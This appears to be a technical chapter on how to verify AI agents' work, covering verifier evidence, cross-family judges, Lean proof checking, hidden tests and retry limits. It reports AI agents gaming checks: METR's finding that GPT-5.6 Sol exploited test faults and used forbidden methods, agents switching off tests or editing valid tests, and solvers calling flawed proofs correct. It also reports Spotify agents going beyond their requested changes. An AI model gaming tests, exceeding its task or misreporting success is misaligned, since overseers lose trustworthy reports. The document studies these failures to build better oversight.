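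Access to the record explains much of the improvement, but not all of it. Some faults were mismatches between the agent's claims and the final data, and on these the same verifier with the full record raised more false alarms than correct ones. Checking each claim against its source had a smaller effect, and removing that step lowered F1 by 0.03 and the cost by 40%. All the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, doing one kind of work, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to other agents.

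### Looking beyond the screen

VeriCUA separates what the verifier observes from what the agent asserts. A file that contains the edited text is an observation, while the agent's message that it saved the file is only a reason to check. A screen can show text that the agent never saved, so for work on a live machine the verifier needs one piece of stored evidence to confirm that a requirement was met. It needs two separate findings to conclude that a requirement was not met.

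In one test, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three. A judge that saw the final screenshot passed the run, and so did a checking script written by a model. VeriCUA checked the phone's media storage and found the extra videos.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with the screenshot judge in three live environments, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. The last two columns show f/t, where an undecided run counts as a rejection.

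| Environment | Accuracy, screenshot judge | Accuracy, VeriCUA | f/t, screenshot judge | f/t, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 78.4% | 90.5% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 73.4% | 79.5% | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The agents completed only 23.7% of the ScienceBoard tasks, but 77.4% of the runs VeriCUA accepted were correct, a verifier gain of about 54 points. However, VeriCUA accepted only 60% of the successful runs. It may perform better on OSWorld than the table shows, because Sun and colleagues estimate that the benchmark's own checker was wrong in about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false accepts.

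In an ablation on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs with screens alone, and its accuracy was 77.0%. When it could also read files and databases directly, it reached a verdict on 82% of runs and its accuracy rose to 90.5%. It wrongly accepted three failed runs in each condition.

The advantage is smaller when the verifier has only a recording. On 1,019 recorded runs, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, and a single call to the same model was right 87.0% of the time. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the single call scored 57.0%, but a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on those runs and 89.7% on the full set. VeriCUA also used about ten times as many tokens as three simpler judges combined. If nobody kept the machine's final state, using a better model may make more sense than running a longer investigation.

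VeriCUA follows the procedure above, except that it inspects the machine before writing its requirements, because the task may not say where an app stores its notes. Scripts that a model wrote without this step sometimes searched the wrong place, and their false-accept rate on ScienceBoard was 21.7%, compared with 5.4% for VeriCUA. But the machine already contains the solver's result when VeriCUA inspects it, so the verifier might mistake what it finds for what the user wanted. Sun and colleagues tell the model to base every essential requirement on the instruction, and to use the machine only to interpret that instruction and locate evidence. Inspecting a copy of the machine from before the solver started would be safer.

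### When more evidence doesn't help

Claw-Eval keeps its evidence outside the agent's control. Simulated services, such as an email system, record every request they receive in their own logs. The grading scripts and reference answers reach the agent's workspace only after the agent has stopped. A program checks for actions that the task forbids, such as emailing someone the user never authorised, by comparing the recorded actions and service logs with a fixed rule.

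Ye and colleagues then gave a model, Gemini 3 Flash, the full transcript with every tool call, along with the source code of the grading program. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules had caught, and 15 of the 118 failures to recover from errors such as an overloaded service. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which system had flagged each case, confirmed all 12 safety violations and 13 of the 15 recovery failures. These counts leave out any violations that the rules also missed.

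Adding the service logs did not help. The model missed the same 12 safety violations and one more recovery failure, and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. Ye and colleagues conclude that the rules did better because a program applied them mechanically, while the model failed to apply them reliably to a long text.

This result can be reconciled with Sanayei and colleagues' finding that access to the action record matters a great deal. The model in Claw-Eval had already seen every tool call, so the logs mostly repeated what it had, whereas the verifiers that Sanayei and colleagues tested without the record had no other direct evidence of what the agent had done. They also found that mechanical comparisons added nothing to accuracy, probably because few of the claims in their tests were exact and because their checking model read one short passage at a time. A verifier needs enough evidence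 to decide each requirement. Beyond that, narrow questions and fixed rules help more than additional evidence.

### Passing on what the verifier still needs

Isolation can remove information that the verifier needs. In one Claw-Eval task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, and the contact list contains three people with that name. The agent should ask the user which one. If the user answers that it is the one in Finance, a verifier that has only the original email can't tell whether the message went to the right person.

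The verifier should get everything the user wrote, in order and word for word. If the user answered "yes, the second one", the verifier also needs the question the user was answering, even though the solver wrote it. A clarification changes the specification, so it belongs in the requirement list before the verifier opens the solution.

Some requirements concern how the solver worked, such as a rule that it must consult the bank account before reporting a total. The final report may look the same whether or not the solver followed the rule. In Sanayei and colleagues' tests, 411 of the 2,586 requirements were of this kind. When they removed the action record from their verifier's input, F1 fell by 0.15, but that test included seeded faults that only the record could reveal. On the 411 requirements from ordinary tasks, the best verifier without the record still scored 0.90, compared with 0.97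 for theirs.

In both situations, it is tempting to let the solver summarise what happened. The original material can nearly always replace the summary:

| What the solver might report | What to pass to the verifier |
|---|---|
| "The user confirmed it was Zhang in Finance." | The question and the user's reply, word for word |
| "I sent the message." | The email service's own log of the request |
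| "I checked the account before reporting the total." | The tool calls and their results, in order |
| "I saved the report." | Read access to the folder, or a snapshot of it |
| "All tests pass." | The program and a way to run it |

The action record should keep each call, its inputs, its result and its time, but not the solver's reasoning between calls. If the record is too long to read in full, the verifier can search it. When Sanayei and colleagues loaded the whole record into the verifier's context, F1 rose by only 0.01 and the cost tripled. They also have a separate model write a short guide to the record. The verifier may use the guide to find evidence, but may not treat the guide itself as evidence. Removing the guide left accuracy unchanged and raised the cost by 15%.

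Sometimes the solver's reply is part of the solution, for instance when the user asked a question or wanted a summary of the report. The verifier then has to see the reply, and Sanayei and colleagues give theirs an excerpt. Their verifier may use it to judge what the agent told the user, but not as evidence that the agent did what it claimed.

Even a carefully prepared package will contain some of the solver's own words, in code comments, file names or saved notes. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text written to sway the verifier can still mislead the model calls in their system. A comment that a function "checks ownership on every route" is a claim of success, just as a chat message would be, and the verifier should test it by requesting another user's document through each route.

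## Choosing the model or tool that verifies

Two verifiers that receive the same material can reach different verdicts because they follow different policies. A verifier's *policy* consists of its model or tool, its instructions, its method, and its rule for accepting. One policy for the circle program is to tell a Qwen model to look for three points that the program gets wrong, have it compare the program with a grid search, and accept if 10,000 triples turn up no counterexample. Another is to ask the same model whether the program looks right, and accept if the answer is yes. The two policies could have very different false-accept rates f and true-accept rates t, so a figure for "Qwen as a verifier" means little without the rest of the policy.

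The model is the easiest part to change, and there are four main options:

| Verifier | What it costs | What it may still share with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | Another run of a model already in use | Knowledge, habits of reasoning, and its reading of unclear wording |
| A relative from the same family | Another run, cheaper if the relative is smaller | Much of the training data and training method |
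| A model from another family | Another run, plus a second provider or a second model to host | Public training texts, textbook methods and common misconceptions |
| A mechanical checker, such as a test program or a proof checker | Work to state the task formally, then usually little per check | The formal statement, if the solver wrote it |

A system can combine these options. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) describes one in which a small model only proposes candidates and a layer outside the model decides whether to accept them.

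### A comparison of 37 open models

Lu and colleagues compared the first three options using 37 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine benchmarks, which covered logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science and two parts of a general knowledge exam. Each verifier received a problem and a solver's answer, reasoned about them, and classified the answer as correct or incorrect.

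The researchers first tested whether verifier gain predicts how much a solver improves when it can retry until a verifier accepts its answer. They tested 144 pairs of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and verifier gain predicted the improvement more closely as the number of attempts rose from three to ten.

Gains from verification were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked another model in its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family. Better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Reasoning training similarly made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at judging other families'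 answers, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

To see whether similarity between solver and verifier explained this, Lu and colleagues converted the text of each solution into a vector and measured how close two models' solutions were on average. The more similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within model families and across them. Across families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

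Part of the advantage of crossing families may come from which solvers these averages include. A strong model's cross-family average covers solvers of every size, including tiny ones whose mistakes are easy to spot, while its self-verification average covers only its own mistakes, which are fewer and probably harder to spot.

The study may also understate the advantage, because some pairs it counts as cross-family have a common ancestor. The DeepSeek-R1 models in this size range are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its large model.

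The study included no frontier systems. Its results may not apply to them, because Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges' errors are correlated even across providers.

Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A Sudoku solution is much easier to check than to find, whereas a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't tell whether an answer is right. For factual questions, giving the verifier a reliable source will probably help more than switching to a different model.

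### When another provider's verifier found less

Sion and April's result seems to be the opposite. A fresh copy of the solver's model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught more of their seeded faults than GPT-5.5 did. After they repaired their test software, Sonnet still had more detections, with 221 out of a possible 230 compared with 200 for GPT-5.5. Before the repair, GPT-5.5's tests caught 72.9% of the faults on the documents service, while the solver's own tests caught 77.1%.

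The two findings are compatible. Lu and colleagues report averages over many pairs of models, so the outsider could still be the weaker tester in a particular pair.

The studies also used different kinds of errors. Lu and colleagues' verifiers judged wrong answers that the solvers had actually given. In Sion and April's study, Sonnet had not made any mistakes that a second copy could repeat. Other companies' models wrote the faults for two of the three services, so Sonnet had no more connection to those faults than GPT-5.5 did. The experiment therefore measured how well each model tests software, but not whether Sonnet overlooks its own mistakes.

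When the candidate verifiers are about equally capable, one from a different model family than the solver is a reasonable default. A large difference in ability can outweigh the benefit of a different family, and the only way to tell whether it does is to test the candidates on wrong solutions from the actual solver.

### A different design with the same errors

A verifier with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with *decision models*, which work like classifiers. These models read a text and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing reasoning.

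In one study, two decision models (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) and three low-priced language models (from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek) judged the same 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, taken from seven datasets with human ratings. The texts included chemistry answers, health advice, essays by language learners and chatbot dialogues. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

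Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 84 wrong verdicts on graded criteria in which Jev was most confident. The language models gave 252 verdicts on the same items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the language models' errors were independent of Jev's, 50.3% would have matched, based on how often each model gives that wrong answer on comparable items. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors nearly as often (94.8% for Jev's and 79.8% for the Decider's).

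This limits cascades, a common way to save money in which a cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a better judge. A cascade can be more accurate than the second judge alone only if the first is right on some cases that the second would get wrong. When the second judge was one of the low-priced language models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. On most of the datasets, though, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost.

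Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors fell on items that the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. That would make the shared errors less serious, but a team that relies on a second judge to catch a misreading would still miss it.

All five judges rated a text by reading it, without running a program or looking anything up. The study doesn't test whether a different method would have made their errors overlap less, but other evidence suggests that it can.

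### Changing the method

A verifier can use a different method from the solver's by putting the answer back into the original problem. Suppose a solver has to find every x for which √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives x² − x − 6 = 0, which has the solutions 3 and −2. A verifier that repeats this algebra will confirm both. Substitution shows that 3 is right, because √9 = 3, and that −2 is wrong, because √4 is 2, not −2. This check is quick and avoids squaring, the step that introduced the error.

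Lu and colleagues cite three papers that apply a similar idea to language models. In these papers, Weng, Wu, Jiang and their respective colleagues hide part of the question and have the model predict it from the answer. For example, if pens cost €3 each and the solver says Anna bought four, the model should predict €12 for the hidden total.

Sometimes an answer can be checked faster than it can be computed even when the task seems to offer no shortcut. Freivalds described such a check for matrix products in 1977, although Lu and colleagues say that checking a product is no easier than computing it. To test whether AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector x of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For n × n matrices, this takes a number of steps proportional to n², instead of n³ for the usual multiplication. If C is wrong, a single trial misses the error with a probability of at most one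 half, so 20 independent trials all miss it less than once in a million. This bound holds for every wrong C, provided that the solver doesn't know the vectors in advance.

Checking answers by substitution doesn't reveal missing ones. A solver that divides both sides of x² = 3x by x gets 3, which satisfies the equation, but loses the solution 0. Finding 0 requires solving the problem another way, such as by rewriting the equation as x(x − 3) = 0. A second solution takes about as much work as the first, and it helps only if it avoids the faulty step. A model told only to solve the problem again may well divide by x too, so the instructions should name a different method.

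Another option is to instruct the verifier to find an error instead of giving an opinion, provided the acceptance rule counts only objections the verifier can demonstrate. Deng and colleagues built a similar condition into Arbiter's reward.

### Two checks by one model

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) changed the method twice while keeping the model the same. The system turns a planning problem written in ordinary language into an optimisation model (variables, constraints and a goal). Standard software then finds the best solution, and it can run without errors even if the optimisation model lacks a constraint. For instance, if the task is to send as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs, a language model may omit the constraint that the water leaving each intermediate reservoir must equal the water entering it. The problem description often leaves this out because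 it is obvious.

The first check covers the model's structure. Before the modelling starts, one agent summarises the problem's type and constraints. Afterwards, a second agent turns the finished model back into the same kind of summary, and a third compares the two. The other check covers the solution. One agent explains the solution's numbers in words, and another looks for absurdities, such as a reservoir that releases more water than it receives.

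With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the system solved 64.3% of the problems in five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% when the same model answered directly. Some of the improvement came from the initial summary. Liu and colleagues removed the two checks one at a time. On 100 industrial problems, accuracy fell from 45% to 29% without the structure check and to 41% without the solution check. On 211 complex linear problems, it fell from 66.7% to 55.2% and 53.1%, respectively. Each check therefore contributed something the other didn't, even though the same model carried out both.

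The structure check can miss a constraint that was left out of the summary. The solver builds its model from the same summary that the check uses as its reference, so the constraint can be absent from both without causing a mismatch. The solution check starts from the original text, so it may detect the omission.

Liu and colleagues also tested the checks on 30 of the industrial problems, with one correct model and nine deliberately damaged ones for each. They report these precision figures:

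| Check | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| Solution | 93% | 91% | 86% |

They also describe recall, the share of damaged models that the checks caught, as high. These results are hard to interpret. Nine in ten of the models were wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%. The precision of 83% is also hard to reconcile with a high recall. Each difficulty level had only ten correct models that a check could wrongly reject, so under the usual definition this precision means that the checks caught at most about half of the 90 damaged ones. Liu and colleagues may have calculated precision differently. The structure check also had a correct reference to compare against in this test, which it would not have in normal use. The experiments that removed one check at a time are better evidence that the method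 works.

### Verifiers trained to find errors in proofs

A proof in ordinary language can't be checked by substituting numbers or running a program, so the verifier has to read it. Models used to be poor at this because their training had usually rewarded correct final answers, which a faulty argument can still reach. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier specifically to find faults in proofs.

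The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on the same scale. The verifier received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for each proof, where s′ was its own score and s was the mathematician's.

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and justifying it with made-up errors. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. Adding this judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed just as accurate.

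Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a solver. When the solver had to write a proof and assess it in one reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They responded by basing 76% of the reward on the quality of the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the solver's own assessment, so the solver earned more for reporting an error in its proof than for calling the same proof correct.

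The final system uses one model to write and assess proofs. For hard problems, it writes 64 proofs, assesses each 64 times and revises the best. It stops when a proof passes all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds of revision. Human experts judged that it solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

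Training the solver and verifier together gives up much of the verifier's independence. Shao and colleagues started the solver's training from a copy of the verifier and later merged the two. They also trained the solver to write proofs that the verifier would accept. As the solver gets better at this, the verifier misses the errors in a growing share of the wrong proofs that remain.

The verifier's later training could reinforce such gaps. In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic ones. If repeated assessments found no genuine problem in a proof, the system labelled it correct and used it for training. A proof with an error that the verifier never recognises would therefore be used as an example of a correct proof. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but the training has no way to find an error that both the verifier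 and the meta-verifier overlook.

If the verifier has a 10% chance of noticing an error on each check, it will miss the error 64 times in a row only about once in 850 cases, but repetition doesn't help with an error it can't recognise. So this kind of training is a good way to make a solver more accurate, but the resulting system is still checking its own proofs, and anyone who needs an independent check has to get it elsewhere.

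The reward can instead come from a formal verifier, as it does in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) for logical reasoning in ordinary language. Training the solver can't make the verifier less strict, because the formal rules don't change.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were, and an invalid step can pass only if the kernel has a bug.

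A Lean proof can still rest on something unproved, because Lean lets an author leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry" or add a new axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and the list also shows any use of "sorry", so a script can catch both.

As with formal counterexamples, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original. Suppose the solver of the circle task translates "the points fit inside a circle of radius r" as "the circle through the points has a radius of at most r". Its faulty program satisfies that statement, so Lean will accept a proof that the program is correct. Small conventions can cause similar trouble, such as dividing by zero, which gives 0 in Lean's standard mathematical library. Three points on a line form a triangle with no area, so the formula abc/(4K) gives a radius of 0. The statement then implies that the points fit inside any circle,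 however far apart they are.

A proof checker can also work with a model. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a language model reads the records of chip simulations that have passed all their tests and looks for behaviour that contradicts the specification. It turns each suspicion into a formal claim about the design, and the system reports a bug only if a formal check confirms it. This method found 41 bugs that the tests had missed in four components of the OpenTitan chip, and the search for contradictions raised no false alarms on the unmodified designs. Writing the formal claims was the weakest step.

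### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository as cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

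A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's claim that an internal audit discovered the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

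Lean's kernel would reject an invalid step caused by a sign error. But OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and some of the corrections changed the results' statements or hypotheses. A kernel takes the statement and hypotheses as given, so formalising a proof does not protect against a mistake in them.

It therefore matters who writes the formal statement. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. This is harmless for the proof steps, because Lean's kernel checks them regardless of who wrote them. But the formal statement reflects the model's own reading of the problem, and a misreading could go unnoticed unless someone else compares the statement with the original problem.

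Formalising a proof no longer always takes prohibitively long. OpenAI said that its model spent 88 hours on its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalisation and verification took another 17 hours.

Without a formal proof, a reader has to rely on someone's judgement. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that its writer, a mathematician, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". Unless the model can point to a faulty step, that verdict is weak evidence, because nobody knows how often it rejects correct proofs of this difficulty. Human experts also struggled. One of them, a senior colleague of the writer, found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

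The safest way to get a faithful formal statement is to have someone other than the solver write it from the original problem, and to freeze it before the solver starts. If the solver has already written one, a model that sees only the formal version can translate it back into ordinary language for comparison with the original problem, much as Liu and colleagues do with optimisation models. Testing the statement on cases with obvious answers also helps. In the circle task, for example, a formal statement is wrong if it implies that three points spread along a kilometre of straight line fit inside a circle with a radius of one metre.

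## Settling disagreements and returning the work to the solver

Even a well-chosen verifier will sometimes reject a correct solution, and the share of its rejections that are mistaken rises as the solver improves. Suppose a solver gets 95% of its tasks right, and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the correct solutions and catches 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 2,000 solutions, 1,900 are correct, and the verifier rejects 95 of them. It also rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones. So 95 of its 185 rejections, or about 51%, are mistakes. If the solver got only 80% of its tasks right, the same verifier would be mistaken in 80 of 440 rejections, or about 18%.

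A verifier's rejection is a reason to investigate before changing the solution, because a solver that acts on a mistaken rejection may break a correct program.

### The order of inquiry

The cheap steps come first where possible, and a script can do several of them before anybody has to interpret the task.

1. Confirm that the test ran. The log should show that the test called the solution and got an output. A missing library can look like a failed requirement, and this step would have exposed the bug in Sion and April's test software.
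2. Check that the specification permits the input.
3. Trace the demanded result to a sentence of the specification. If no sentence supports it, the verifier has invented a requirement.
4. Reproduce the failure in a clean environment, more than once, because some tests pass and fail unpredictably.
5. Decide whether the fault lies in the solution, the test or the specification.
6. Send any real ambiguity to the person who set the task.

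Similar failures in the document service can have different causes. Under the service's specification, sessions expire after 30 minutes without activity. In each case, the test passes only if the program refuses Anna's request for her file, but the program returns the file.

| What the test did first | Where the fault lies | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Left the session idle for 31 minutes | The solution | The solver gets the counterexample |
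| Kept the session active for 31 minutes | The test | The verifier corrects the test and runs it again |
| Left the session idle for exactly 30 minutes | The specification | The person who set the task decides |

A person or a model in a fresh context should make this decision, because the solver and the verifier that wrote the test would each be judging their own work. If a model decides, it should be given the specification, the input, the observed result and the result the test required. Polling more models is less reliable than it seems, because their errors overlap.

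In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a single agent that writes tests for a missing function in a Python project, writes the function, runs the tests, and may then change either the function or the tests. They ran it with three models on 455 such functions and scored the results with the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw. The agent sometimes changed correct code to fit a wrong test, or dropped a valid test to fit wrong code. These mistakes accounted for 3% of the failures with GPT-5-mini, 5% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8% with a small Qwen model, so blaming the wrong side was a fairly rare cause of failure, at least where the agent could revisit its decision in the next round.

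Faults in the specification should be fixed in the specification itself, because correcting only the program or the test would leave the next reader with the same problem. When Egashira and colleagues built their benchmark, they had agents write programs and tests from each draft specification, then classified each failure as bad work by the agent or a fault in the draft. They corrected wrong passages and added missing detail until faults in the specification caused fewer than 5% of the failures of the generated tests. They already had a reference test suite that settled what each program should do. New software usually has no such reference, so whoever wants the program has to decide. That person's answer belongs in the specification, where both the solver and the verifier will see it.

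### What to send back

If the solution is at fault, the solver needs the failing input, the observed result and the violated requirement. For the circle program, the whole message could be:

- Input: the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), with r = 3
- Observed result: "no"
- Requirement: the answer is "yes" whenever some circle of radius r contains all three points

The solver can reproduce the failure from this and work out the cause. The solver would also learn from the test code how the verifier generates its inputs and how fine its grid is, and could then fit the program to those choices.

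The message doesn't suggest a repair because a verifier that designs one will next be checking its own idea. If it advised the solver to compare r with half the longest side, the program would handle the obtuse triangle above correctly but would wrongly return "yes" for an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 and r = 0.55. A verifier that proposed the formula is likely to accept the program anyway, since Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own patches too generously.

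A solver might also add a special case for the one input it received, so the verifier should keep similar inputs in reserve. One such input is the points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1) with r = 4. The correct answer is "yes", but the faulty formula gives a radius of 5 and the answer "no".

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes verifiers hidden in much the same way from agents that make routine changes across thousands of software components. An agent can request a check but isn't told what the check does or how. The verifiers activate automatically based on the project's files and return only the most relevant error messages, or a very short message if everything passed. They all run again before the agent can submit a change, and any failure blocks the submission. Spotify justifies this design mainly on practical grounds, because the agent doesn't have to learn each build system or read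 long logs.

At Spotify, a model acting as judge compares the agent's change with the original request after the other checks. Spotify added the judge because some agents did more than they were asked, such as restructuring code or switching off unreliable tests. The judge vetoes about a quarter of sessions, and in about half of those the agent then corrects itself.

Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, and the veto rate alone doesn't show how accurate the judge is. If the judge catches 90% of bad changes and rejects 5% of good ones, a veto rate of 25% means that about 15% of the vetoes are mistaken. If it instead rejects 20% of good changes, the same veto rate means that about 74% are mistaken. When an agent recovers from a mistaken veto, it has only changed good work until the judge accepted it.

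### Why some tests stay unseen

Every counterexample the solver receives becomes a test it can see, and passing visible tests is weaker evidence than passing hidden ones. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, most of the failed functions had passed the agent's own tests before failing the project's hidden ones. Some of the agent's tests were valid but too weak to expose the error, and others were wrong.

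The same study contains evidence against freezing tests. When the agent could revise only its code, the share of functions that passed the hidden tests fell from 78.2% to 70.1% for GPT-5-mini and from 90.8% to 79.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A wrong test in a frozen suite keeps pushing the code in the wrong direction. This supports allowing tests to be corrected, but it doesn't show that the solver should control the corrections. The experiment had no separate verifier, so it is unknown whether letting one decide each disputed test would have worked even better.

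In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests for larger programs. They gave the agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents saw the specification and the visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The hidden tests combined the same features, as a user would. For a database, separate visible tests checked whether the program could join two tables and group rows, and a hidden test did both in one query.

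Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, whichever model they used. But Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap grew with program size. Among the worst runs (the 90th percentile), it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap entirely.

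Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare when they inspected the programs, although they call the gap "reward hacking", which suggests that the agents were gaming the tests. The problems they found seem mostly more ordinary. In one database, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not work together. The database passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The hidden tests are also harder, since each needs several features to work at once, so some gap would appear even if the agent had never seen a test.

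When the agents could see tests that combined features, the results were mixed. Seeing the tests cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on a C compiler, and it made little difference on several other tasks.

Hidden tests help most when they cover a kind of requirement that the visible tests leave out. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs to guide development, and the compiler handled all of them correctly. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The developers' suite contained only valid programs, so adding more of them would not have revealed this problem.

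Solvers can also satisfy a check without doing the task at all, and how an evaluator scores such runs can decide the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. The model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out, and METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those runs:

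| Runs in which the model cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these three figures a robust measurement. Its standard method is to count the cheating runs as failures. A verifier that judges finished work should do the same, because a pass obtained by cheating doesn't show whether the solution works. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, so it was not a neutral choice. All three figures also depend on METR noticing the cheating.

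### Limiting the rounds

Each time the solver revises a wrong solution and resubmits it, the verifier has another chance to accept a wrong solution by mistake. If the verifier passes 10% of wrong solutions, a solver that submits five wrong versions has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one accepted, assuming the verdicts are independent. Successive versions usually resemble each other, which could lower that figure, but a solver that learns from each rejection could raise it.

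Useful corrections also tend to come early. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the agent could take up to ten rounds. Between the first and fifth rounds, the share of functions that passed the hidden tests rose by 7.5 percentage points with GPT-5-mini, 11.7 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4.0 with Qwen. The next five rounds added 0.9, 2.6 and 0.9 points. On the larger programs in SpecBench, more search did not reliably narrow the gap between results on visible and hidden tests, and the worst gaps often grew.

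These results don't give a number of rounds that suits every task, but they do support setting a limit in advance. When the solver reaches that limit, the work should go to a person or a different solver, along with the record of the failures. The solver shouldn't choose when to stop, because with Qwen, the agent sometimes ended the task while its code was still failing its own tests.

A revised solution needs a full check, including of the conditions the previous version met, because a repair can break something else. The final check should include tests whose results the solver has never received. If the solution fails one of these tests and the solver receives the counterexample, that test is no longer hidden, and the verifier needs a new one.

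### Letting the solver reply

So far the solver has only received counterexamples, but sometimes it should also answer them. The bug in Sion and April's test software was found only because a solver disputed the failures. Questioning the solver can also expose a hidden assumption. If the solver that wrote the circle program were asked why the third point matters when the other two are farther apart, it would have to say that the program uses the circle through all three.

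In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a solver model gives an answer with three to five supporting claims, each of which can be checked separately. A verifier model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the solver defends the claim or changes its answer. The two models keep separate histories, so the verifier never sees the solver's private reasoning. If the verifier has not reached a decision after 12 turns, the exchange ends in rejection.

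An answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the solver has never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues treat a change under questioning as a sign that the solver was unsure to begin with. Another reason to exclude changed answers is that the verifier's earlier questions were about a different answer.

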